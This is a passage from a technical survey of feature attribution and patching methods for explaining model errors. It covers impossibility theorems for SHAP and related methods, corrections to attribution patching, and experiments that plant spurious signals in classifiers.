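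Yin and Neubig tested contrastive attribution on 12 kinds of grammatical choice, such as "themselves" or "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". In each, a grammatical rule identifies the earlier word that determines the correct choice. Contrastive attributions from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo identified that word better than ordinary attributions, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the choice. The results show better attribution only if the models rely on the word that the rule identifies, which is likely but not certain.

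Contrastive attribution requires a specific correct token at the position where the model went wrong, not just a label saying that the answer is wrong. The "barking" example shows that the choice of alternative token changes the explanation. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for suitable token pairs in failures on standard benchmarks. Four language models each proposed the earliest token at which an answer left a correct path, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. Tan and colleagues then looked for an alternative token that led to a correct answer when they put it in that position. They also required a logit difference above 1 between the two tokens, because rounding alone can shift the difference by about 0.5. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a suitable pair, and the attributions were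 informative for only some of those.

If the right token is already known, the system can output it, so the attribution is more useful for preventing similar errors later than for correcting the present one. When the right answer is unknown, the system can still contrast its answer with a plausible alternative, but the attribution then explains why the system produced its answer rather than the alternative, without showing whether that answer was wrong.

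### Attribution to components

Ablation is the most direct way to test a component. It replaces the component's output with zero or an average and measures how the error changes when the model is run again. In the example classifier, each term of the formula can serve as a component. For the misclassified healthy patient, switching off the fever term lowers the score only to 0.6, so the decision is still wrong. Switching off the tag term lowers it to 0.4, and switching off the joint fever-and-tag term lowers it to 0.5, so either change corrects the decision. For the ill patient whom the classifier missed, no ablation helps, because the only active term besides the constant is the one for the shadow.

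Activation patching can find components whose state in the failed run was missing something. It runs the model on a case it gets right and saves the internal states, which researchers call activations. It then runs the model on the failed case, copies one saved state into it and lets the rest of the computation continue. If a component has state a in the failed run and a + δ in the correct run, the effect of the patch is

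Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

where M is any measure of the error, such as the loss or Δℓ. To compare cases, researchers often divide this effect by the whole difference in M between the failed and the correct run. A result of 1 then means that the patch restored the correct run's value completely, and a negative result means that it made matters worse.

The outcome depends on which correct run supplies the states. Suppose the donor for the missed patient is an ill patient with a shadow and a tag, who scores 0.7. Copying the tag term into the failed run raises its score from 0.4 to 0.7, which fully recovers the donor's score, although the tag has nothing to do with the illness. A good donor differs from the failed case only in what is relevant to the error. In laboratory studies, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ by a word or a name. Tan and colleagues point out that such pairs are often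 hard to construct for real failures, whose prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

This method has produced mixed results in studies of language-model errors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a model fails to report a pairing stated earlier in the prompt. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token's state separately. In three model families, patching late attention layers restored the right answer, while late MLP layers corrupted it. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) examines factual errors and reports that patching single layers did not identify any layer or group of layers responsible for recovering the correct token.

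A model's internal state can also reveal an error without providing a way to correct it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a signal in the internal states of reasoning models that helped identify wrong solutions. Copying states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem lowered accuracy, to 0.35 in a model with 3 billion weights and 0.33 in one with 7 billion. If those states controlled the outcome, copying them should have helped. It failed possibly because two solutions to the same problem can take different routes, so a state from one does not fit into the other.

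### Attribution patching and its errors

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a medium-sized model, contains 14,336 neurons. Testing combinations of components takes exponentially more runs, as does testing combinations of features.

Attribution patching estimates all the single-component effects at once from gradients:

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

The formula assumes that M keeps changing at its initial rate, the gradient ∇M, over the whole distance δ. One backward pass computes the gradient for every component.

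In the example classifier, attribution patching can overestimate the effect of a patch on the loss. Let M be the squared loss for the misclassified healthy patient, and let the patch change the tag from 1 to 0. The score falls from 0.7 to 0.2 and the loss from 0.49 to 0.04, so the true effect is −0.45. At the starting point, the loss changes by 0.7 per unit of the tag, so attribution patching predicts −0.70. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible for a square. The score is linear in the tag, so the whole discrepancy comes from the squaring.

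Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that in language models too, most of the error comes from how the rest of the network reacts to the patch, and little from local curvature at the patched component. The curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Earlier corrections had relied on local curvature, but when Zhang and Wang used it to correct the estimates, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

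They add the next term of the standard series expansion:

corrected Δ̂ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the state changes. It is far too large to compute in full, but the product Hδ takes only one more backward pass. In the example, the extra term is 0.25, and −0.70 + 0.25 gives exactly −0.45. The result is exact only because the loss is a simple square. In a real network some error remains, and it grows with the cube of the patch's size. Dividing the patch into K smaller steps and correcting each one shrinks the bound on that error by a factor of K².

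Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and in the fact task it has to give a known fact.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
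| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well on some tasks but barely works on facts. For Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. The patches were made with swapped names and random replacement words, so the table does not show how accurate the estimates would be for a model's own mistakes.

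A high ratio of the correction term to the original estimate can be a warning that the estimate may be inaccurate. In the toy example, the ratio is 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. For Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off. One attention head in GPT-2, a unit that detects repeated words, had the seventh-largest true effect in the name task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Its ratio was 1.32. The correction moved it up to 12th, so a program that inspected only the ten top-ranked heads would still have missed it.

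Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the discrepancies to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It uses some of them on a representative sample of components and applies the median error in that sample as a correction to every unmeasured component. It uses the rest on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

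The sample has to be representative. Using the median error of the largest components instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Guided-AP's speed advantage also depends on the task. It brought the error down to 1% of the total effect 7.9 times faster than checking the largest estimates on the name task, but checking alone was faster on a grammar task.

Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts of the same kind, which might suit a system that keeps making one type of mistake. This cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% on fact completion, but raised it by 52% on the name task with Qwen2.5-7B. Where it helped, it took an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the measurements used, so a system investigating a single failure would do better with the single-prompt version.

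*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming a constant rate in another way, for attributions to input tokens. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen tokens masked, then replaces each gradient with the average slope between the two runs. For the squared loss in the example, the score moves by 0.5 and the loss by 0.45, so the average slope is 0.9 and the predicted effect is again exactly 0.45 in size. The token scores therefore add up to the measured change in the log probability of the model's whole response, including its reasoning. On six tasks that hide facts in long texts, the top-ranked tokens recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant evidence than those of FlashTrace, another recent method. DeltaTrace explains a response whether it is right or wrong, so explaining an error still requires contrasting the response with a correct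 one.

### Attribution to representations and weights

A program can learn which components matter instead of testing them one at a time. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component an adjustable score. At each training step, the program picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components alone and replaces the states of the others with states from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour as well as possible. Because k varies, the ranking should work for both small and large groups of components, including components that matter only together.

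On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of methods for locating components, this approach scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. Arora and colleagues caution that the benchmark's measure has no upper limit and depends mostly on large groups of components, so it may not reward finding the few that matter most. The method learns one ranking from many pairs of inputs, so it can show which components a task depends on, but a single failure provides little data for this.

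A component with a large patching effect may not be the source of the fault, since it may only pass on a signal from an earlier layer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore copy weights instead of activations. They take two models with the same architecture, one of them further trained to follow instructions. Keeping the input fixed, they copy one component's weights at a time from the further-trained model into the other. They score each component by the share of the difference between the models that its weights restore, measured on an internal state associated with following instructions. The components whose weights mattered most were in early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers mainly gathered and forwarded the output of those components, and later components turned it into text.

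Testing every neuron this way takes too many runs, so Sun and colleagues use a gradient estimate for the initial search:

estimated effect = Σ (trained weight − original weight) · ∂F/∂weight

where F measures how close the internal state is to the desired one. The sum runs over the component's weights. This is attribution patching applied to weights, and it makes the same assumption of a constant rate.

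Weight patching can trace the error of neglect, which could not be attributed to any feature. Suppose a second version of the example classifier gives the shadow a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.3 and is otherwise the same. Copying that weight into the original raises the missed patient's score from 0.4 to 0.7, while copying any other weight changes nothing. This identifies the shadow's weight as the cause of the miss, although raising it would also raise the score of every healthy patient who has a shadow for some other reason. The test also requires a second model that already handles the case correctly, which a system might have if it keeps earlier versions of itself and the error appeared only after an update.

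## What can be proved about reading a model from its attributions

An attribution reduces a model's behaviour on many altered inputs to one number per feature, so different models can produce the same numbers. Several proofs show how different those models can be. This matters for self-correction because a system would use an attribution to predict how its model responds to a change, such as removing the metal tag from an X-ray.

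### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

Suppose a model has a single feature, which can take any value from −1 to 1, and the baseline is the uniform distribution over that range. The feature's SHAP value is then the model's output minus its average output. At x = 0, this value is 0 for f(x) = x, for f(x) = −x and for any constant model. Nobody could therefore tell from the attribution alone whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

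Models that behave identically near the input can also get very different attributions. If f(x) = x up to x = 0.2 and the line continues with a different slope β beyond that point, the average output is 0.16(β − 1), so the SHAP value at x = 0 is 0.16(1 − β). Two models that agree on every input below 0.2 can therefore have attributions of 1 (β = −5.25) and −1 (β = 7.25).

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a general theorem. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test between two hypotheses about what the model does when one feature moves by at most δ from its present value. Under H₀ the output might rise with the feature, for example, and under H₁ it might fall. A test h takes the attribution and returns the probability of choosing H₁. Two numbers describe its quality:

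- Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping H₀, for whichever H₀ model makes that probability lowest.
- Sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing H₁, for whichever H₁ model makes that probability lowest.

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and a test that always chooses H₁ scores 0 and 1. Any test that ignores the model has a specificity of exactly 1 − sensitivity. The theorem states that every test based on an attribution that is additive to the output and linear satisfies

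specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP with marginal removal and integrated gradients both have the two properties. The theorem does not cover LIME, whose attributions need not add up to the output.

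The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes some values more than δ away. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that follow either hypothesis near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

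The proof first constructs a model that combines a chosen local pattern, such as a rising output, with any target attribution φ. The model follows the pattern within δ of the input and continues outside that range as a straight line with an adjustable slope. Additivity and linearity imply that the feature's attribution equals the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the slope shifts that average without changing the model near the input, so some slope makes the attribution exactly φ.

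We can build one such model for H₀ and another for H₁, both with the same φ. The test receives the same number in both cases, so it returns H₁ with the same probability p. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, which gives the inequality.

The theorem doesn't cover the fever and the tag in the example classifier, because each is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the theorem's result to extend to discrete features that take more than a few values. The theorem also concerns changes smaller than the distance to at least part of the baseline. If a model has one feature and the baseline is a single value, the attribution is exactly the effect of replacing the feature with that value. With several features, interactions can make the two differ, as they did for the fever.

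### Typical models

A worst-case theorem does not rule out that attributions work well for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They check whether the attribution at x = 1 has the same sign as the slope of f there. If the baseline is centred on zero and the average of xⁿ over it is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models. For example, when a = 1, n = 2 and the average of x² is 0.6, the slope at x = 1 is 1 but the attribution is −0.6.

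They also trained ten neural networks on each of five standard tabular datasets and three sets of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

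SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, averaged gradients and a version of LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a gradient to describe them well.

These tests concern small changes to a feature's current value, whereas SHAP compares that value with a baseline that may be far from it. The tests show that a common way of reading SHAP is unreliable, but they do not measure how well SHAP finds features whose complete removal would change the output. The image tests were especially demanding because they treated each pixel as a feature, and changing one pixel rarely affects the output much.

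People read attributions the way the tests assume. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. A self-correcting program would make the same mistake if it ruled out every input with a near-zero attribution as a possible cause of an error.

### Querying the model directly

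The gradient shows how a model's output responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature, which SHAP cannot. It is 1 for f(x) = x, −1 for f(x) = −x and 0 for a constant model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test can have perfect specificity and sensitivity within a small enough neighbourhood of the input. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too, because a model may be flat at the input and steep a short distance away.

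Running the model again works at any distance. To find out whether a feature affects the output, a program can sample n values of the feature within a range of width δ and check whether the output ever moves. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the program wants to detect any change of at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this procedure never raises a false alarm and has

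sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1, the range δ is 0.05 and the change to detect, ε, is 0.01, then 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity above 90%.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For p features, the formula replaces 0.4 with 0.4^p. Ten pixels of a watermark then require roughly 20,000 runs, and twenty would require about 200 million. A matching lower bound shows that no other way of choosing queries can do much better in the worst case, although real models may be far easier to search.

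A system that can rerun itself can often use less computation by answering a narrower question. Checking whether this patient would still be labelled ill without the tag takes one run of the example classifier. The score falls to 0.2, so the answer is no. KernelSHAP would make the same run among many others and then average the results, which would lose this individual answer. It therefore makes sense for a program to use attributions to shortlist suspects, and then to test each one with the specific change in question.

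The shortlist can still leave out the right feature, and direct queries still have the problem of unnatural inputs. A query about one patient also does not show how removing the tag would affect other patients.

### When an explanation is informative

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns particular questions about a model's local behaviour. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything substantial about the model at all. They start with a class of models that could have produced a known prediction and keep only those that would also have produced the given explanation. An explanation counts as informative if the remaining models are, as a class, less able to fit random labels on a random sample of points. This ability, called Rademacher complexity, is a standard measure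 of a class's flexibility.

If a model is known to be linear, its output and gradient at one point determine it completely. If it may also have tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at a point may describe only a ripple, so it is no longer informative. Preventing this requires limiting how quickly the gradient can change from one point to the next, not just how steep the model can be.

SHAP uses a much larger part of the input space, but it has a similar limit. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at a point depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with that point. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of data using leaves so small that they avoid all those inputs, while still having the required average. The SHAP values therefore don't restrict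 the tree's outputs on the sample.

SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, but this guarantee can be weak. The proof uses samples of at least 2^K points for trees of depth K, which is about a thousand points at depth 10 and a billion at depth 30. Also, by definition, SHAP counts as informative if flexibility falls at all, however small the drop.

Günther and colleagues argue that a useful explanation of one decision should narrow down how the model could behave at other points, because the common methods calculate their explanations from that behaviour. This is their reply to the objection that an explanation is only supposed to account for a single decision, not to reveal the whole model. Their result is most damaging for an outsider, such as an auditor who receives one explanation and knows little else about the model. A system examining itself has its own weights and can compute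 as many outputs as its computing resources allow.

They also suggest adding information to the explanation. A gradient is informative about any model of limited steepness if it comes with a guarantee that gradients change slowly within a stated distance. A rule is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if every input that satisfies it gets the same label. Both additions describe a region instead of a point, and a repair needs such a description to work on more than one case. Sampling nearby inputs would give a program some evidence for such a guarantee, but not proof.

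### Important features with a SHAP value of zero

Another group of critics works with small models whose behaviour anyone can check by hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give this example with two yes-or-no features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

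In the last row, feature 1 equals 1, which makes the output 1 whatever the value of feature 2. Yet if all four rows are equally likely, SHAP gives 0 to feature 1 and 0.25 to feature 2.

The average output is 0.75. Adding feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after feature 2 lowers it from 1.25 to 1, so the two contributions cancel and feature 1's Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 gets a nonzero value because it affects the expected output when feature 1 is unknown. More sampling would not help, because these values are exact. Two more runs of the model would show that changing feature 1 moves the output from 1 to 1.5 and changing feature 2 leaves it at 1.

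Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a larger value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues also describe similar cases in continuous models.

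SHAP divides the difference between an output and the average output among the features, and in the example feature 2 does account for that difference under Shapley's rule. A defender could therefore answer that SHAP was never meant to measure relevance in this sense. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a program using SHAP to choose which input to change would still choose the wrong one. How often this happens in trained models is less clear, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the frequency of such functions to future research.

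The critics' alternative, nuSHAP, keeps Shapley's rule but changes the value of a group. A group is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the table, all the credit then goes to feature 1. For the misclassified patient in the running example, only the fever and the tag together guarantee the label "ill", so each would get 0.5 and the missing shadow would get nothing. These values correctly imply that removing the fever or the tag could change the decision, but they don't show that the tag affects the score more.

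Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the highest ranks. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small iris dataset to 0 on images of handwritten digits. The two definitions clearly disagree in practice, but the comparison had no independent record of what caused the errors, so it does not show which ranking is better at finding the causes.

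### Correlated features and retraining

All the problems so far arise with a single fixed model. Retraining adds another problem when features are correlated. Suppose a hospital's X-rays always carry both a metal tag and a printed code. A classifier could learn to use either, and incidental details of training, such as the random seed, might determine which.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

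- It is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the attributions of the model it describes.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

"Complete" has a different meaning here than in other papers, where completeness means that the attributions add up to the output. The paper's introduction also wrongly describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both.

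The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that when two features are interchangeable, as the tag and the code are here, training can produce one model that relies more on the tag and another that relies more on the code. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and if the ranking is also stable, it must put the same feature first for both models. It then contradicts the attributions of one of the models, so it is not faithful.

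Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each logical step. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Their more detailed results, such as how much more important one of two correlated features can look than the other, also rely on assumptions about how particular kinds of model learn. For boosted trees, they derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two features' importances, where ρ is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.9, one of two equally useful features could look about five times as important as the other, although they add a correction to this formula to match their experiments.

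A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable attributions in 68% of them. For perfectly interchangeable features, the order can flip in half of all training runs. The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models separately and averages their SHAP values. This makes the ranking stable but incomplete, because interchangeable features are tied. Averaging at least 25 models reportedly brings the rate of flips below 1%.

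Whether a system should average attributions across training runs depends on its goal. To trace an error the deployed model made, it needs that model's own attributions, even if another training run would have produced different ones. An average might give the tag and the code equal importance when the deployed model uses only the tag. But if the planned repair is to delete the tag and retrain, the average is useful because it shows that the new model may switch to the code. The theorem is about the overall importance of features across a dataset, so it does not directly settle how stable the attribution of a single error is.

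### Stable attributions and useful directions

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that an attribution cannot always provide recourse and also vary smoothly from one input to the next. An explanation provides recourse if it shows a person what to change to get a different decision, such as approval for a loan that an algorithm refused. A system looking for a change to its input that would reverse a wrong output faces much the same problem.

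An attribution counts as providing recourse if it points towards an achievable change that improves the outcome enough. For some continuous models, any attribution method that provides recourse at every input where such a change exists must be discontinuous somewhere. This holds for every method that assigns numbers to features, including methods whose numbers don't add up to the model's output.

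The model f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose a user can move x by at most 1 and needs to raise the output by at least 0.25. Moving right works for any x above −0.375, and moving left works for any x below 0.375. An attribution that provides recourse must therefore be negative for inputs below −0.375 and positive for inputs above 0.375. If it varies continuously, it must pass through zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work.

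The same thing can happen with familiar methods. Fokkema and colleagues consider a program that accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. In one rejected picture, the two averages were the same, so a small change to either would hardly have affected the squared difference, and the gradients were zero everywhere. SHAP and LIME also gave flat maps that suggested no useful change, even though darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable.

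When the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues favour recourse over smoothness. They also suggest returning a set of useful directions instead of just one. In the example, the set would contain both "left" and "right" for every x between −0.375 and 0.375, so the attribution would not have to pass through zero. Such a set would suit a program that can try several changes and keep whichever works. Jumps could cause more trouble for a program that groups similar errors by their attributions, because two nearly identical errors might end up in different groups.

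Recourse is also not the same as repair, since adding a metal tag to the missed patient's X-ray would count as recourse.

### Do Shapley values have a causal meaning?

The choice between marginal and conditional removal has become a dispute about causes. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal by distinguishing a patient's real features from the numbers entered into the model. An infection may cause both a fever and a shadow on the lung, but the entered numbers are the only causes of the model's output, and a program can change one of them without changing the others.

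In the notation of causal inference, do(X = x) means forcing X to take the value x, as opposed to observing that it has that value. If a program forces the inputs in a group S to the patient's values and leaves the rest to vary as they normally do, the expected output is

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side equals the value that marginal removal gives to the group. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the shortcut in the SHAP software is the right definition, and that attempts to "improve" it by estimating conditional averages are mistaken. Their argument does not require knowing how fever, infection and shadows affect one another in the world.

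In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that both ways of removing a feature have serious drawbacks. Marginal removal can create impossible inputs. If one column of a table is the product of two others, replacing it alone produces a row where that relationship no longer holds. A developer could build a model that discriminates on real inputs and behaves fairly on these artificial ones.

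Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but its results depend on which columns the dataset includes. Suppose that half the comparison patients have a fever, half have a tag independently of the fever, and none has a shadow. For the misclassified patient, conditional Shapley values give 0.225 to the tag and 0.125 to the fever. If we add a column for the hospital's name that always matches the tag and that the classifier ignores, the tag and the name get 0.108 each and the fever gets 0.133. The fever now ranks first, although the classifier has not changed. Under marginal removal, the name would get zero and adding it would not change the other two attributions.

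Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional removal. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers working on risk management prefer conditional removal because unrealistic inputs can inflate the attributions of highly correlated features. They also describe a compromise that changes inputs as marginal removal does but keeps only plausible combinations. Janzing and colleagues' argument strengthens the case for marginal removal when the goal is to trace a model's own errors.

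Even so, a marginal Shapley value is an average over many interventions, so it may not match the effect of any one of them. Feature 1 in the two-feature table, which has a value of zero, is an example.

Effects in the outside world require much more. *CAS* (2026) contrasts the quantity that LIME and SHAP explain, f(x) − f_base, with the effect of an action on a real outcome:

E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x]

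Here Y(a₁) is the outcome if someone takes the action, and Y(a₀) is the outcome if they don't. Estimating this difference requires, among other things, a well-defined action, data on comparable cases with and without it, and no hidden difference between those cases that affects the outcome. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) applies Shapley's rule to real outcomes under interventions, but needs a causal model of how the features affect one another.

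A system could rarely meet these requirements for a patient, since it cannot give someone a fever to observe the effect. Meeting them for its own classifier would be much easier, because it could set the fever input to 0 and rerun the classifier.

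## Experiments with faults planted on purpose

Proofs such as the random-guessing theorem show that attributions can be misleading for some models. To test attributions on a particular model, researchers build a known defect into it and check whether the attributions reveal it.

### How to plant a fault

The LIME paper of 2016 included an early example, a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) turned the idea into a numerical test. If someone pastes the same kind of object, such as a dog, into every training image of every class, the object does not help identify the class. An attribution should therefore give the pasted area less importance than the part of the original image that the object covers.

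Adding a feature to the data does not guarantee that the model will use it. A network might classify X-rays from the lungs alone even if a tag predicted the label perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) addresses this by reassigning labels so that the original features no longer predict them well, then adding a feature that does, such as a watermark. The model can then reach high accuracy only by using the planted feature. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out more generally that the features that determine the label may differ from those a model relies on, so the two need separate standards of correctness.

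### Four kinds of fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in the training data, the weights and the inputs. They tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients.

| Fault | How they planted it | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
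| Wrong labels | They flipped 10% of the training labels | A mislabelled image got nearly the same map as it did with the right label |
| Damaged weights | They replaced trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer | Some methods gave nearly the same maps as before |
| Unfamiliar inputs | They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other subjects | Some maps resembled those of a network trained on clothing |

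The structural similarity index, used here to compare two maps, is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In the background test, the network told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when no animal was present, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. Compared with an ideal map that highlights only the background, LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58, while two gradient variants scored below 0.08. Every method scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient target, but part of that target came from an attribution map of the empty background, which makes a high score easier to reach.

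For mislabelled images, the attribution maps from a correctly trained network and the faulty one had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. Both networks probably relied on the same parts of the animal.

The methods that missed the damaged weights included guided backpropagation, which changes the usual rules for passing gradients back through a network. A self-correcting program using such a method could get much the same diagnosis whether its last layers worked or not.

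When inputs are unfamiliar, a program might detect a difference between attribution maps that a person would miss. Integrated gradients produced similar-looking maps of the same garment for a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits (similarity 0.69), but the correlation between the two pixel rankings was about zero (−0.003). To make this comparison, the program would need a second network trained on the right kind of input.

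Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate models from 1 (definitely do not sell) to 5 (definitely sell). Across three attribution methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the network with the misleading background and 4, 4 and 3 for a normal network. Participants rejected the models with other faults more firmly, mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

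### Known and unknown signals

In the background test, the experimenters knew what the fault was. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions also help someone who does not know.

They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, and added one of three signals to the training images of a single class. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, a tag reading "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty. To check that a model really relied on the signal, they defined a spurious score:

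spurious score = P(model predicts the marked class once the signal is added | it predicted another class before)

They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Three comparisons then measured how useful the attribution maps were:

- Known signal: the spurious model's map of an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high similarity is good.
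- Unknown signal: the spurious model's map of an image without the signal, compared with a normal model's map of the same image. A high similarity is bad, because nothing looks unusual.
- False alarm: the normal model's map of an image with the signal, compared with the spurious model's map. A high similarity is bad, because a sound model looks faulty. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the signal.

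For the tag in the hand X-rays, the average similarities were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The attributions revealed the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them and looked at images that contained them, but did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone looking for it. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag but also gave the most false alarms, which is consistent with the 2020 tests, where it was insensitive to the weights.

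Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal, but their results are less clear-cut. By their rule of thumb, similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, and three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 on all three datasets. The maps of spurious and normal models therefore did differ on images without the tag. But a developer with only one model has nothing to compare it with, and a difference between two maps doesn't show that a tag caused it, because two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce different maps.

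A study with 200 participants tested this more directly. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated, again from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some were warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings. TCAV measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user defines, and training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

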